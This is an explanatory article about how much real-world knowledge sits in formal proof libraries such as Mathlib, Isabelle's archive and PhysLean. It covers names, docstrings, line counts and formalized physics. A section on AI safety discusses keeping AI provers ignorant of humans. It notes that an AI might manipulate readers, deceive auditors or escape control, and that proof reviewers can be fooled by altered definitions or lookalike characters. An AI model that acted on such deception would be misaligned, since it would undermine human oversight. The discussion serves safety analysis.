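# World Knowledge in Formal Proof Corpora: Names, Docstrings and Formalized Domains

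## What a proof corpus contains besides proofs

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, mathematical statements and proofs. It checks that each proof establishes its statement. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, hoping to combine the reliability of a very small proof checker with the convenience of automated proof search. Few users start from bare axioms. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a user imports definitions and theorems from a library, writes a new statement in Lean and proves it. Once Lean has accepted the proof, the theorem can join the library for others to build on. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has grown in this way since 2017 and now holds about 285,000 theorems.

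Libraries like this also serve as training data for AI provers, which are models that write proofs. A proof corpus is a body of machine-checked definitions, statements and proofs used for training. A model trained only on such a corpus could still learn more than mathematics, because people wrote the files for other people to read. The files contain comments in English, their authors' names, and theorem names that are partly English. Some libraries also reach well beyond pure mathematics. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the current articles in the Archive of Formal Proofs, the large Isabelle collection, analyse or verify particular algorithms. Elsewhere, people have formalized mechanics, auctions and operating systems. This raises the questions of how much such a corpus contains about the actual world, how much of that a model could learn,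 and how much of it anyone could remove before the data stop being useful.

### From typed text to checked proof

The code a person types into Lean differs a good deal from the expression Lean finally checks. According to Lean's reference manual, a parser first turns the characters of a file into a syntax tree. Elaboration then translates the tree into a much plainer core language by expanding abbreviations, working out the types the writer left unstated, and running tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of a proof. The result, called the elaborated term, leaves nothing implicit. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid, then checks this term. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

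*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, explains this division through the de Bruijn criterion. If every proof ends up as a term in a small core language, a reader can ignore how it was found and trust the checker. Even if a tactic is enormous and full of bugs, the theorem holds as long as the kernel accepts the term the tactic produces. Strictly, this applies to proofs that are exported to a file and checked outside Lean; otherwise, the reader must also trust the parser and the elaborator. Independent kernels already exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so people can check one against another.

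### One declaration, part by part

Here is a short theorem from Mathlib. The notes after the double dashes are additions, and dots mark omitted text.

```lean
/- … -/                               -- file header: copyright, licence, authors
/-! # Infinitude of the primes … -/    -- module docstring, for the whole file

/-- Euclid's theorem on the **infinitude of primes**. … -/   -- docstring
theorem exists_infinite_primes         -- name
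    (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p :=  -- statement: some prime p is at least n
  let p := minFac (n ! + 1)            -- proof: take the least factor of n! + 1
  have f1 : n ! + 1 ≠ 1 := …           -- n! + 1 is not 1
  have pp : Prime p := minFac_prime f1 -- hence p is prime
  have np : n ≤ p := …                 -- a smaller p would divide n!, hence also 1
  …                                    -- so p is the prime we wanted
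```

A docstring is a comment in ordinary language that explains a declaration or a file. Baanen and colleagues report that Mathlib's automatic style checks require both the header and the module docstring in every file, except for files that only import others. As a result, practically every file in the library contains personal names and English prose.

The kernel uses none of that. It works on the statement and the proof, and only after elaboration, when the statement looks roughly like this (the full term also specifies which ordering the sign ≤ refers to):

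```
∀ Nat, Exists (fun Nat => And (LE.le #1 #0) (Nat.Prime #0))
```

Numbers replace the letters *n* and *p*. They count outwards from the place of use, so #0 is the variable introduced last and #1 is the one before it. Lean keeps the letters in the term as labels, but according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, only the pretty printer, the program that displays terms to people, uses them.

The kernel cannot ignore the theorem's name entirely, because declarations refer to one another by name. But it only needs each name to be unique, so that it can look up the right declaration. If somebody replaced `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` with `foo.7`, here and in every later proof that cites it, the kernel would accept the same mathematics. `Nat.Prime` in the statement could be renamed in the same way. The exceptions are a few built-in names, such as those for equality and natural numbers, which kernels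 rely on directly.

Mathlib's maintainers often rename things. Baanen and colleagues describe a system that keeps the old name usable for some months, with a warning that points to the new one. In Mathlib's current documentation of this file, for example, a theorem next to Euclid's has a new name, and the old one remains as an alias dated 9 July 2026. The date is a small fact about the project's history that no proof needs.

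Even what reaches the kernel includes more than mathematics. Names reach it, including any English words in them. Lean's core language also allows string literals, which can hold arbitrary text, so a definition may contain a whole sentence. If someone has formalized the rules of an auction, those rules are definitions like any others, and the kernel uses every part of them.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant prover

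What a proof corpus contains besides proofs matters for AI safety. An AI prover can play the same role as a tactic in Lean. It proposes a proof and the kernel checks it, so nobody needs to trust the prover. This would hold even if the prover were far more capable than its users and had aims of its own. A prover that also had no information about people or the world would have less to work with if it ever tried to do harm.

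The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, a thought experiment named after the standard axioms of set theory, isolates the checking half of the idea. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still escape control. He objects that it could manipulate the person who reads its answers. Alice replies that nobody will tell it about humans, and Bob answers that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. She finally proposes a machine that outputs proofs of theorems fixed in advance, for a verifier that returns a single bit and is then destroyed. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that the machine is now useless, because people seldom know precisely which theorem they need. When Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems as well, he withdraws his agreement because that would give it a rich channel for influencing its readers.

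In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant make a fuller case for ignorance, asking researchers to put more effort into AI systems that do not model humans. Their main argument is that human models make audits less reliable. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the design looks good to inspectors. If the AI has no model of what people approve of, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has such a model, the design may look good only because the AI used the model. They add that deceiving people and breaking into secure systems are much easier with a good psychological model of humans. Theorem proving is one of their examples of a task that can be specified without reference to people.

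The audit argument doesn't matter for the validity of a proof, because a kernel checks that mechanically and can't be persuaded. But the kernel only checks that a proof matches its statement, not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. In Mathlib, a comment explains that `Nat.Prime` means a number that is at least 2 and whose only divisors are 1 and itself. If somebody changed the definition to "odd number" and left the comment alone, a correct proof of the altered theorem would pass, and the theorem would still look like Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Rothgang notes that humans still have to review the definitions in formal proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes ways to exploit this deliberately, such as redefining something deep in the chain of dependencies where no referee will look, or using characters that resemble the expected ones. A minimal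 checker has no defence against these tricks. They all depend on guessing what a human reader will overlook, so a prover's ignorance of people would add protection here that the kernel can't provide.

STEM AI, a proposal that took up Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to make sure that it considers nothing else. According to the accompanying analysis, which is fairly pessimistic in places, a model confined to these problems could still build another model that isn't, and a system without any grasp of humans would be of little help in making other AI systems safe for humans. The proposals also differ in what they leave out. STEM AI is meant to be ignorant of people, but its training includes physics.

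Guaranteed safe AI, a more recent family of approaches, by contrast requires a prover to have some knowledge of the world. Its designs combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The proof is only as good as the world model, so a prover that works on such proofs has to be given a formal description of some part of the world. As verified proofs become more useful outside mathematics, the corpus of such proofs will contain more knowledge of the world.

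The whole programme also faces objections. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, and that even puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. Critics have added that avoiding human models greatly reduces performance and rules out close human supervision of a system's reasoning, because a system supervised this way is likely to learn about its supervisors. None of this refutes the modest version, in which an ignorant prover is only somewhat safer than a knowledgeable one, but that version still depends on whether the training data would leave the prover ignorant.

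### Four classes of world knowledge

World knowledge means information about the actual world, as opposed to what follows from definitions. It includes the fact that people connect the theorem that there are infinitely many primes with someone called Euclid, but not the theorem itself, which would hold whatever the world was like. World knowledge in a proof corpus falls into four classes.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
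|---|---|---|
| Mathematical culture | Who proved what, what mathematicians call it, which results they find notable | Euclid's name in the docstring above |
| Physical facts | Laws and constants of nature | The laws of motion in a formalization of mechanics |
| Human institutions and behaviour | Law, markets, organisations, how people act | The rules of an auction; the licence in a file header |
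| Real computers and software | Actual machines, programs and their limits | A model of an operating system; a command that raises Lean's time limit for a hard proof |

Some of these classes matter more to the safety argument than others. Knowing who proved the prime number theorem hardly makes a prover more dangerous. When Kumar and Garrabrant write about manipulation, they are worried about knowledge of institutions and behaviour. Knowledge of real computers would help a prover break out of a secure one. A raw count of "leaked" facts would mix these classes together, and mathematical culture could easily dominate the count because nearly every Mathlib file has a header naming its authors.

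The border between proofs and world knowledge is not perfectly sharp. A theorem about auctions follows from its definitions and would be true even in a world without auctions. But someone chose those definitions because auctions exist, and a reader who saw many such theorems might begin to suspect that they do.

### Three questions and two kinds of model

Whether the corpus mentions Euclid, whether the model has learned facts about him, and whether deleting the docstring would remove that knowledge are three different questions that are easy to confuse.

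Reading and counting can settle what the corpus states, but the answer depends on the form of the data. Source files contain everything shown above. The export files that Lean produces for external checkers contain names, expressions and declarations, so they omit the comments but keep the English in the names.

A model probably learns less from the name "Euclid" than a human reader would. Someone who has been to school connects it with a Greek who wrote a famous book. A model that had met the name only in Mathlib could connect it with certain theorems and with other words in the comments. It is doubtful that this amounts to knowing anything about a person, and only experiments on trained models can show how far such associations extend.

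Removing the names and comments from a proof corpus leaves the statement and proof of Euclid's theorem intact, along with the pattern of which theorems depend on which. From these, a model may still be able to infer some of what the comments stated outright.

The answers to the second and third questions also depend on the kind of model. A formal-only model starts from random weights and trains only on formal data, so any world knowledge it has came from that data or from inference on it. A general model trains on ordinary human text before it trains on proofs. Scrubbing (removing or replacing the parts of a corpus that carry world knowledge) makes sense as a safety measure for a formal-only model, but it cannot remove what a general model has already learned about Euclid, auctions and operating systems from other text. A general model might well restore Euclid's name to the stripped theorem.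 That would be good evidence that the theorem's structure is enough to identify it for a model already trained on text about Euclid, but very weak evidence that a formal-only model could produce the name.

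## How much of a proof library is ordinary language

About a fifth of the non-blank lines in Mathlib are comments, which a simple program can recognise. The English inside names is harder to measure, and there seems to be no published figure for any proof library. Names probably take up more of the text than comments do, although many consist of abbreviations that are only loosely English.

### Lines

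When Mathlib reached two million lines in October 2025, van Doorn announced it on the Lean community's chat (*2 million*, 2025). Julian Berman replied with the output of two common line counters, cloc and tokei, run on Mathlib together with its Archive and Counterexamples, two smaller collections of one-off proofs. The percentages below follow from his figures.

| | cloc | tokei |
|---|---|---|
| Comment lines | 296,057 | 335,980 |
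| Blank lines | 377,629 | 339,551 |
| Code lines | 1,253,919 | 1,252,077 |
| Comments as a share of all lines | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| Comments as a share of non-blank lines | 19.1% | 21.2% |

cloc and tokei report nearly the same number of lines of code. Nearly all of the difference between their counts comes from about 38,000 lines that cloc counts as blank and tokei counts as comments, probably the empty lines inside long comments. Both totals come to 1.93 million lines. Berman guessed that the official figure of two million covers every file in the repository.

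Line counts are a crude measure of language. If a proof step has a short English remark after it, the whole line usually counts as code. A line with only a closing comment mark counts as much as a line with 100 characters of prose, the maximum under the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines*. Comments also contain formulas and fragments of Lean. Berman wasn't sure that either program counts Lean well.

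Some of the comment text is boilerplate. A standard file header is at least five lines long, and Berman's count covered about 7,200 files, so headers account for roughly 36,000 lines, or 12% of the comment lines that cloc found.

### Declarations

Mathlib has grown since then. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations in a later version. Other recent counts are much higher. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives two totals for a version from February 2026.

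| Count | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 254,173 | Asher and Pellegrino | Theorems, definitions, instances and types that an author wrote |
| 308,129 | Li and colleagues | Declarations in their dependency graph |
| about 420,000 | Rothgang | 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically |
| 499,732 | Li and colleagues | All Mathlib constants in Lean's environment, the table of everything Lean has accepted |

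The gap exists mainly because Lean generates many declarations automatically. When someone tags a theorem about multiplication in groups with `to_additive`, Lean produces the corresponding theorem about addition, with its own name and proof. Li and colleagues found 18,659 such pairs. Another tag, `simps`, generates routine lemmas from a definition, and Lean adds further lemmas for internal use.

Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, wanted to compare large proof libraries by counting keywords such as `theorem` and `def`. The replies explained that the totals on Mathlib's website include the output of the `to_additive` and `simps` tags but leave out internal lemmas. An older copy of that page, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, shows 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. Asher and Pellegrino leave out everything that such tags generate, along with aliases and the code that extends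 Lean itself.

The lowest count is the most useful measure of how much language the library contains, because it leaves out names that nobody wrote, such as the `add_comm` that Lean generates from `mul_comm`. A dataset extracted from the compiled library will include these generated names and, judging by the counts above, could contain about twice as many names as people wrote.

Huch's keyword method would also have missed some famous results. One reply points out that Mathlib contains roughly the Heine–Borel theorem as an instance, a fact registered so that Lean can find it automatically. The instance is named `instProperSpaceReal`, which contains neither "Heine" nor "Borel".

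### How Mathlib builds a name

The Lean community's *Mathlib naming conventions* include a dictionary for turning symbols into words. The sign < becomes `lt`, ≤ becomes `le`, + becomes `add`, and ∈ becomes `mem`, for "member". A theorem's name usually describes its conclusion. If that isn't enough to identify the theorem, the author adds hypotheses after the word `of`. The aim is to let users guess a name, or find it by typing the first few letters.

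One of the guide's examples is `lt_of_succ_le`, the theorem that if *n* + 1 ≤ *m*, then *n* < *m*. In the name, `lt` ("less than") stands for the conclusion and `of` introduces the hypothesis. `succ` is the successor of *n*, which is *n* + 1, and `le` means "less than or equal to". Anyone with the dictionary could write most of this name from the statement.

The name `exists_infinite_primes`, from the previous section, goes beyond the theorem's statement. `exists` corresponds to ∃ and `primes` to `Prime`, but nothing in the statement corresponds to `infinite`. The statement is only that for every *n* there is a prime at least as large as *n*, and whoever chose the name added a mathematician's summary of it. Name-prediction experiments can help show how often names do this.

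Huch discusses a third example, `fourier_coe_apply`, as a lemma too minor for a textbook. `coe` is short for coercion, a conversion from one type to another that mathematicians usually leave unwritten. `apply` means that the lemma gives the value of a function. `fourier` is the function itself, and other lemmas about it also have the word in their names, so Joseph Fourier's surname appears repeatedly in the code without any information about him.

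In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) counted 1,684 theorems whose docstrings call them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem", of which 1,098 are named after a person. That is less than half a percent of the declarations that people wrote. The count also greatly undercounts the surnames in the library, because it leaves out definitions like `fourier` and all the lemmas whose names build on them.

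Variable names contain much less language. By convention, a group is `G`, a ring is `R` and a field is `K`. `G` and `R` are initials of English words, and `K` comes from the German *Körper*, but a model could learn little from the letters alone beyond which kind of object each one usually stands for.

### What the documentation rules require

The Lean community's *Documentation style* sets out the ordinary-language text a file should contain. A module docstring follows the copyright header and gives a title and a summary. It may also list the main results, explain the notation and design decisions, cite books, papers or Wikipedia pages, and end with keywords for searching.

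The guide's example is a file about the *p*-adic norm, an unusual way of measuring the size of fractions. Its header names Robert Y. Lewis as copyright holder and author, with the year 2018. It also records the file and exact revision of the older Lean 3 library from which this one was converted. The references include a textbook by Gouvêa and a paper by Lewis on a formal proof of Hensel's lemma. The keywords include the spellings "p-adic", "p adic" and "padic". The file is about pure mathematics, but a reader of its comments alone would learn a fair amount about who works on the subject and how the library developed.

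Full bibliographic details are in a separate file, `docs/references.bib`. A training set of only Lean files would leave out that file but still include the citation keys, such as `gouvea1997`, which contain a surname and a year.

Every definition and every major theorem must have a docstring; for ordinary lemmas, docstrings are encouraged but optional. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) explains that a theorem's statement fully describes its content, whereas a definition's type may reveal little. A reader who sees the type ℕ → ℕ, for example, learns only that the function maps natural numbers to natural numbers. Writing and maintaining a description of every simple lemma would take more effort than it is worth. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) similarly argues for documentation in formal libraries generally, because a reader may have to unfold nested definitions and combine several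 theorems that each describe part of a function's behaviour to find out what it does.

Mathlib's prose is therefore concentrated on definitions, where the formal symbols most need explaining. It isn't always exact, and the style guide lets docstrings "lie slightly" about the implementation if they convey the mathematical meaning. In one of the guide's examples, the docstring describes the usual *p*-adic valuation, while the code calculates it from two simpler functions.

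Linters, the programs that check a library's style, enforce some of this. The `docBlame` linter, which lists definitions without docstrings, runs by default, but its counterpart for theorems does not. Mathlib's *The "DocString" style linter* documents another check, which warns about empty docstrings.

The header rules are stricter still. According to Mathlib's *The "header" linter*, the first line must begin with "Copyright (c) 20" and end with "All rights reserved." The licence line must match a fixed sentence word for word, and a list of authors must follow. A guideline quoted in *mathlib file authorship* (Lewis, 2020) says this list names the people to contact with questions about the code, so it doesn't include every contributor. Thousands of files therefore repeat the same licence sentence, and their headers differ only in the year and the names, which makes them about the easiest text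 in the library to delete.

### How much of the code is names

*Concise and consistent naming* (Deissenboeck and Pizka, 2006) measured how much of the code in one piece of ordinary software, the large Java programming environment Eclipse, consists of identifiers. Identifiers made up 33.0% of the 11.8 million tokens (the smallest units of code, such as names, brackets and operators) but 71.5% of the characters, because the average identifier was 9.2 characters long while most brackets and operators were one or two. The paper's table has no row for comments or spaces, so the 71.5% is a share of the code alone.

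Lean code could differ in either direction. It has more one-letter variables and mathematical symbols than Java, but also many long theorem names. The first line of Euclid's theorem is short enough to count by hand:

```lean
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p :=
```

Without spaces, the line has 50 characters, and 32 of them (64%) belong to identifiers. Identifiers also make up 7 of its 18 tokens (39%). The words "exists", "infinite", "primes" and "Prime" account for exactly half of the characters. One line can't establish the shares for a whole library, and this one has an unusually readable name, but its identifier shares are not far from the Eclipse figures.

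A reasonable guess is that identifiers make up half to three quarters of the non-space characters in Mathlib's code. If comment lines and code lines are about equally long, identifiers would make up 40% to 60% of the whole text and comments about 20%. Only part of the identifier text is ordinary language, since it includes every `n`, `lt` and `succ`.

Most of these identifiers are variables or references to things declared elsewhere, and only a minority name new theorems. In the human-written libraries that Asher and Pellegrino measured, the median theorem statement is 31 to 35 tokens long and the median proof is 10 to 17. The theorem's own name is just one of those tokens.

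A reader could replace the guess with a proper count as follows.

1. Download one fixed version of Mathlib and record its revision number. Count the folders that extend Lean itself, such as `Tactic` and `Util`, separately from the mathematics.
2. Run Lean's own parser on every file. A plain text search can mistake the `def` in a theorem called `subset_def` for the start of a definition.
3. Assign every character to one of these groups: space, comment, quoted text, keyword, symbol or number, identifier. Commands such as `simp` and `exact` are a borderline case, so decide where they go before counting.
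4. Separate local variables from the names of declarations and files. Count each name once for the vocabulary of the library, and every time it occurs for its share of the text.
5. Split the names at dots, underscores and capital letters. Compare the pieces with an English dictionary, the abbreviations in Mathlib's naming guide and a list of surnames.
6. Report the shares of characters and of tokens, with and without comments.

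Asher and Pellegrino have published their analysis code, which splits declarations into tokens and leaves out comments, so the third step could build on it.

All of this applies to source files. Elaborated terms would need a separate count, because Li and colleagues found that 74.2% of the links between declarations do not appear in the source and are inserted by Lean during elaboration. These references add many names to the text, but mostly ones that already occur elsewhere.

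### Other proof libraries

Most of the other large libraries have published sizes, but there do not seem to be comparable figures for their comments. The sizes below come from Baanen and colleagues, except for Metamath, which Huch lists among the systems with libraries of over a million non-empty lines.

| Library | Size in lines | How theorems get their names | Where most of the prose is |
|---|---|---|---|
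| Mathlib (Lean) | 1.9 million | Symbols spelled out as words | Headers and docstrings |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | 4.8 million | Authors choose descriptive names | Text passages between proofs, and an abstract for each entry |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | 3.7 million | Mostly an article name and a number | The proof language itself, which imitates mathematical English |
| Mathematical Components, or MathComp (Rocq) | 150,000 | Short components and suffixes | Comments |
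| Metamath's main database | over 1 million | Compressed labels such as `2p2e4` | A description before each theorem, usually with the contributor and date |

A single line counter would not measure ordinary language consistently across these libraries. Isabelle authors write much of their explanation in `text` commands, which are part of the language and not comments, so a program that detects only comment marks would count that prose as code. Mizar's syntax requires English phrases such as "assume" and "hence thesis", which recur in proof after proof and give a model no information about the world.

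Naming habits vary just as much. For the Isabelle proofs about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, the project's *Naming Conventions* call for descriptive names and specifically forbid `foo_5`, but permit abbreviations such as `sts` for `set_thread_state`. MathComp's names are terser. *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020) gives the example `nerodeP`, from a project on regular languages that follows MathComp's conventions. The final `P` marks the lemma as a characteristic property, and the other six letters are the surname of the logician Anil Nerode, so even this short name is mostly world knowledge.

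Open Hub, a site that analyses open-source projects, has the closest thing to a comment count for Rocq, though it covers the Rocq system's own repository and not MathComp. The files written in Rocq's proof language have 13,460 comment lines and 83,267 code lines, so comments make up 13.9% of the non-blank lines, compared with 19% to 21% in Mathlib. This suggests Mathlib is fairly heavily documented, but it is only one comparison, between repositories that serve different purposes.

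### Language in training sets

A training set built from these libraries may contain more or less English than the libraries themselves. Li and colleagues published a dataset of their dependency graph, which records which declarations use which others. It therefore leaves out the explanations, but it still groups declarations by the words in their names.

*TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 388,105 declarations from 25 Lean libraries. Mathlib supplies 90.5% of them. Its declarations are combined from three successive versions, so a theorem renamed between versions may appear under both names. The next largest sources are a physics library with 8,205 declarations and a project on the prime number theorem with 5,108. Some project labels also contain the names of people or companies. For example, `carleson` is named after a mathematician, and `sphere-packing-math-inc` includes a company's name.

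Datasets made for provers can add language in another way. Often the starting point is a problem in English, which a language model translates into Lean. If the dataset keeps the original problem and the model's comments, an entry might look like this invented example:

```lean
/-- A train travels at 60 km/h. How many hours does it need for 90 km? -/
theorem train_time (t : ℝ) (h : 60 * t = 90) : t = 3 / 2 := by
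  -- divide the distance by the speed of the train
  linarith
```

The formal content is that if 60*t* = 90, then *t* = 3/2. Only the comments and the name convey that trains exist, that they move at about this speed and that people measure it in kilometres per hour. Apparently no one has published how much of a recent prover's training set consists of such text, so a dataset described as "formal" may still contain English.

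Libraries written by AI make this more pressing. Asher and Pellegrino examined four, with a combined 10.9 million lines, more than four times as many as Mathlib and the two other human-written libraries in their study. The largest, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million. They did not measure comments, but they found that the AI-generated proofs state more intermediate facts inside the proof, while human authors more often put them in separate, named lemmas. That could mean fewer descriptive names for the same amount of mathematics. But if general models wrote these libraries, a formal-only model trained on one would learn from a general model's names and comments, even if every line were valid Lean.

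## What formalized subjects say about the world

Formalized physics, economics and computing contain fewer claims about the world than their titles suggest. Most of their theorems state what follows if something satisfies certain equations, without establishing whether anything real does. Claims about the real world are mostly in the comments. The main exceptions are numerical constants and models of real computers, whose definitions contain facts that can't be derived by mathematics alone.

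One way to see this is to delete a file's comments, replace every name with a meaningless token and look at what is left. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) contains a suitable small example, a particle moving along a line. The version below is slightly shortened, with notes added on the right to show each line after renaming.

```lean
structure Particle where                   -- structure t1 where
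  mass : ℝ                                 --   t2 : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ                             --   t3 : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass                      --   t4 : 0 < t2

def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=    -- def t5 (x : t1) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2          --   1 / 2 * x.t2 * x.t3 ^ 2
```

The original also has a docstring describing a nonrelativistic particle with positive mass. Without the docstring and the names, only the formula ½*ab*² remains, with *a* and *b* real numbers and *a* positive. Physicists use that formula for the energy of a moving body, a stretched spring and a charged capacitor, so even a physicist couldn't tell from the renamed lines which one the author meant.

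### Theories that hold if their assumptions do

Krippendorf and colleagues then prove that the kinetic energy is never negative. Lean checks the proof but, as with `Nat.Prime`, it does not check whether the definitions mean what their author intended. Experiments are needed to determine whether the definitions fit any real particle.

An author can write physical assumptions in Lean as hypotheses of a theorem, which then applies to anything that satisfies them. The author can also declare them with the `axiom` command, and Lean then accepts them without proof. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against axioms because incompatible ones can undermine everything built on them. The choice also matters for leakage, because an author who declares an axiom asserts the assumption instead of only making a theorem conditional on it.

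Contributors to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, choose their hypotheses, as physicists do when they write a paper, and derive consequences from them. The library has no official list of the laws of nature. Joseph Tooby-Smith introduced it in *HepLean* (2024) as a project to put results from high-energy physics into Lean. It later became PhysLean, and took its current name after a merger with a library on quantum information.

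In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) labels his code as inputs and derived results. The model is a popular extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. It has two Higgs doublets (the fields behind the Higgs boson) instead of one. In the code, the value of a Higgs doublet at one point is a `HiggsVec`, a pair of complex numbers. The potential, which gives an energy for each pair of doublets, is a polynomial with six real and four complex coefficients, whose values are left unspecified. "Stable" means that the polynomial has a lower bound. Without the physical names, the paper is about when a certain kind of polynomial is bounded below, which is a question in algebra. Tooby-Smith found that a widely cited paper from 2006 had answered it wrongly.

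Nobody knows whether a second Higgs doublet exists. A reader with only the formal content could not tell the speculative two-doublet model from the accepted theory, because both appear in the code as definitions and their consequences. Physlib's rule of accepting only mainstream physics does not separate them either, since the two-doublet model also counts as mainstream.

Some of the formal content is nevertheless very specific. Tooby-Smith also uses the gauge group of the Standard Model, SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), which describes the symmetries behind the model's forces. There are infinitely many groups, and pure mathematics gives no reason to single out this one. If a library uses it repeatedly, that pattern remains even if every name is changed, and it is some evidence that the group matters for a reason outside mathematics.

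*No Faster-Than-Light Observers*, an entry by Mike Stannett and István Németi in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, proves its title claim from axioms about observers and light. One axiom is that any given observer finds light moving at the same speed in every direction. The proof would still be valid if the axioms were false of our universe, so it does not by itself show that the title is a law of nature.

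### Two fields with one definition

A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, splits an earlier version of PhysLean into single declarations. It covers 397 files and has separate columns for the code, name, file and docstring. The section on electromagnetism defines an electric field as a function that assigns a vector to each time and place, and it defines a magnetic field in exactly the same way. Without names and docstrings, a reader could distinguish the two only through theorems that treat them differently, such as Maxwell's equations. Even those equations wouldn't be enough in empty space, because (in suitable units) they keep their form if the two fields are swapped and one of them changes sign.

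The same file defines an `EMSystem` as a pair of real numbers, ε₀ and μ₀, which stand for the electric permittivity and magnetic permeability of empty space. It then defines the speed of light as

c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

The code gives no values for ε₀ and μ₀, so it is consistent with light moving at walking pace. The formula is a definition, so it only introduces an abbreviation, though it looks like a physical discovery. One can prove from Maxwell's equations that waves in the electric and magnetic fields travel at this speed. Maxwell's discovery about the world was that light is such a wave, and this definition reflects it only in the docstring, "The speed of light."

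PhysLean also has a file for the speed of light, which PhysLean's *Documentation Verification Report* summarises. Its theorems establish that the speed is positive and that there is a version in which it equals 1, a choice of units physicists often make. The facts about the speed don't include a figure in metres per second. The report lists 83 theorems that use the value, so much of the library depends on such a speed existing.

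PhysLean's contributors deliberately put the physical meaning into English, and the project requires documentation about the physics for every definition and file. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a practice that puts more of this meaning into the formal content. Before accepting a definition, many physics projects require lemmas that characterise it by its symmetries, limits and known special cases. These lemmas work like software tests, because a wrong definition is unlikely to satisfy them all. They also still hold when names are changed, so a carefully reviewed definition is easier to recognise without its name than one written hastily.

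The Hugging Face dataset has two further leaks, both unrelated to physics. Deleting the docstring column would not remove all of the docstrings, because some text, such as the comment about the speed of light, also appears at the end of the code for the previous declaration. The dataset also includes maintenance scripts, one of which prompts an OpenAI model to proofread the library's docstrings. The prompt begins "Answer as if you an [sic] expert mathematician, physicist and software engineer." It is a string inside a definition, so deleting comments and renaming declarations would not remove it.

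### Molecules on a surface

Chemistry in Lean follows the same pattern. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) begins with Langmuir's model of adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to sites on a surface. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure *P* and the number of empty sites *S*. They leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites *A*. In equilibrium the two rates are equal:

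k₁PS = k₂A.

If *K* stands for k₁/k₂, then *A* = *KPS*, and the occupied fraction of the surface is

A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP).

The equilibrium equation is a premise and the last equation is the conclusion. Without names, this is a short algebra exercise with five letters. The accompanying English explains that molecules exist, that they tend to stick to surfaces and that each site is assumed to hold only one. The paper also proves that the surface is empty at zero pressure, then moves on to a model with several layers of molecules, to thermodynamics and to motion.

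*Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) comes closer to data. It presents LeanLJ, a Lean program that calculates energies from the Lennard-Jones formula, a standard approximation of how neutral atoms attract at a distance and repel up close. The project combines proofs about the calculation with a comparison to benchmarks from NIST, the American standards institute. The comparison tests whether the program evaluates the formula correctly but doesn't prove that it does. It also doesn't test whether the formula describes any actual gas.

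### Do proof libraries contain the constants of nature?

At least one does. Foster and Wolff (2026), in *A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements*, build the international systems of quantities and units into Isabelle's types, so that Isabelle rejects an equation between a length and a time. One file of their entry, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory SI_Constants*, contains these numbers:

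| Constant | Number in the definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a transition in caesium | 9192631770 | hertz |
| Speed of light | 299792458 | metres per second |
| Planck constant | 6.62607015 / 10³⁴ | joule seconds |
| Elementary charge | 1.602176634 / 10¹⁹ | coulombs |
| Boltzmann constant | 1.380649 / 10²³ | joules per kelvin |
| Avogadro number | 6.02214076 × 10²³ | per mole |
| Luminous efficacy of green light | 683 | lumens per watt |

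Renaming the constants does not change these numbers. The file introduces them as abbreviations, which Isabelle expands as it reads the text, so the kernel receives 299792458 without the name `speed_of_light`.

The numbers contain less information about nature than they appear to. Since 2019 all seven constants have defined the units, so nobody measures them any more. The metre, for instance, is defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so that figure mainly reflects an international agreement. The file's theorems recover the second, the metre and the kilogram from the constants, which checks that the definitions are consistent but not how fast light moves. A person who also knew that the metre was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator could work out that light would circle the Earth about seven and a half times in a second. A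 formal-only model would have the number but lack the history needed for this calculation.

The file has no constants that are independent of units, which would be purer physical facts. One example is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Its value is about 1/137 in any system of units, and nobody chose it. The file's most straightforward physical fact is probably the melting point of ice, 273.15 kelvin, and only the name `approx_ice_point` connects the number with ice.

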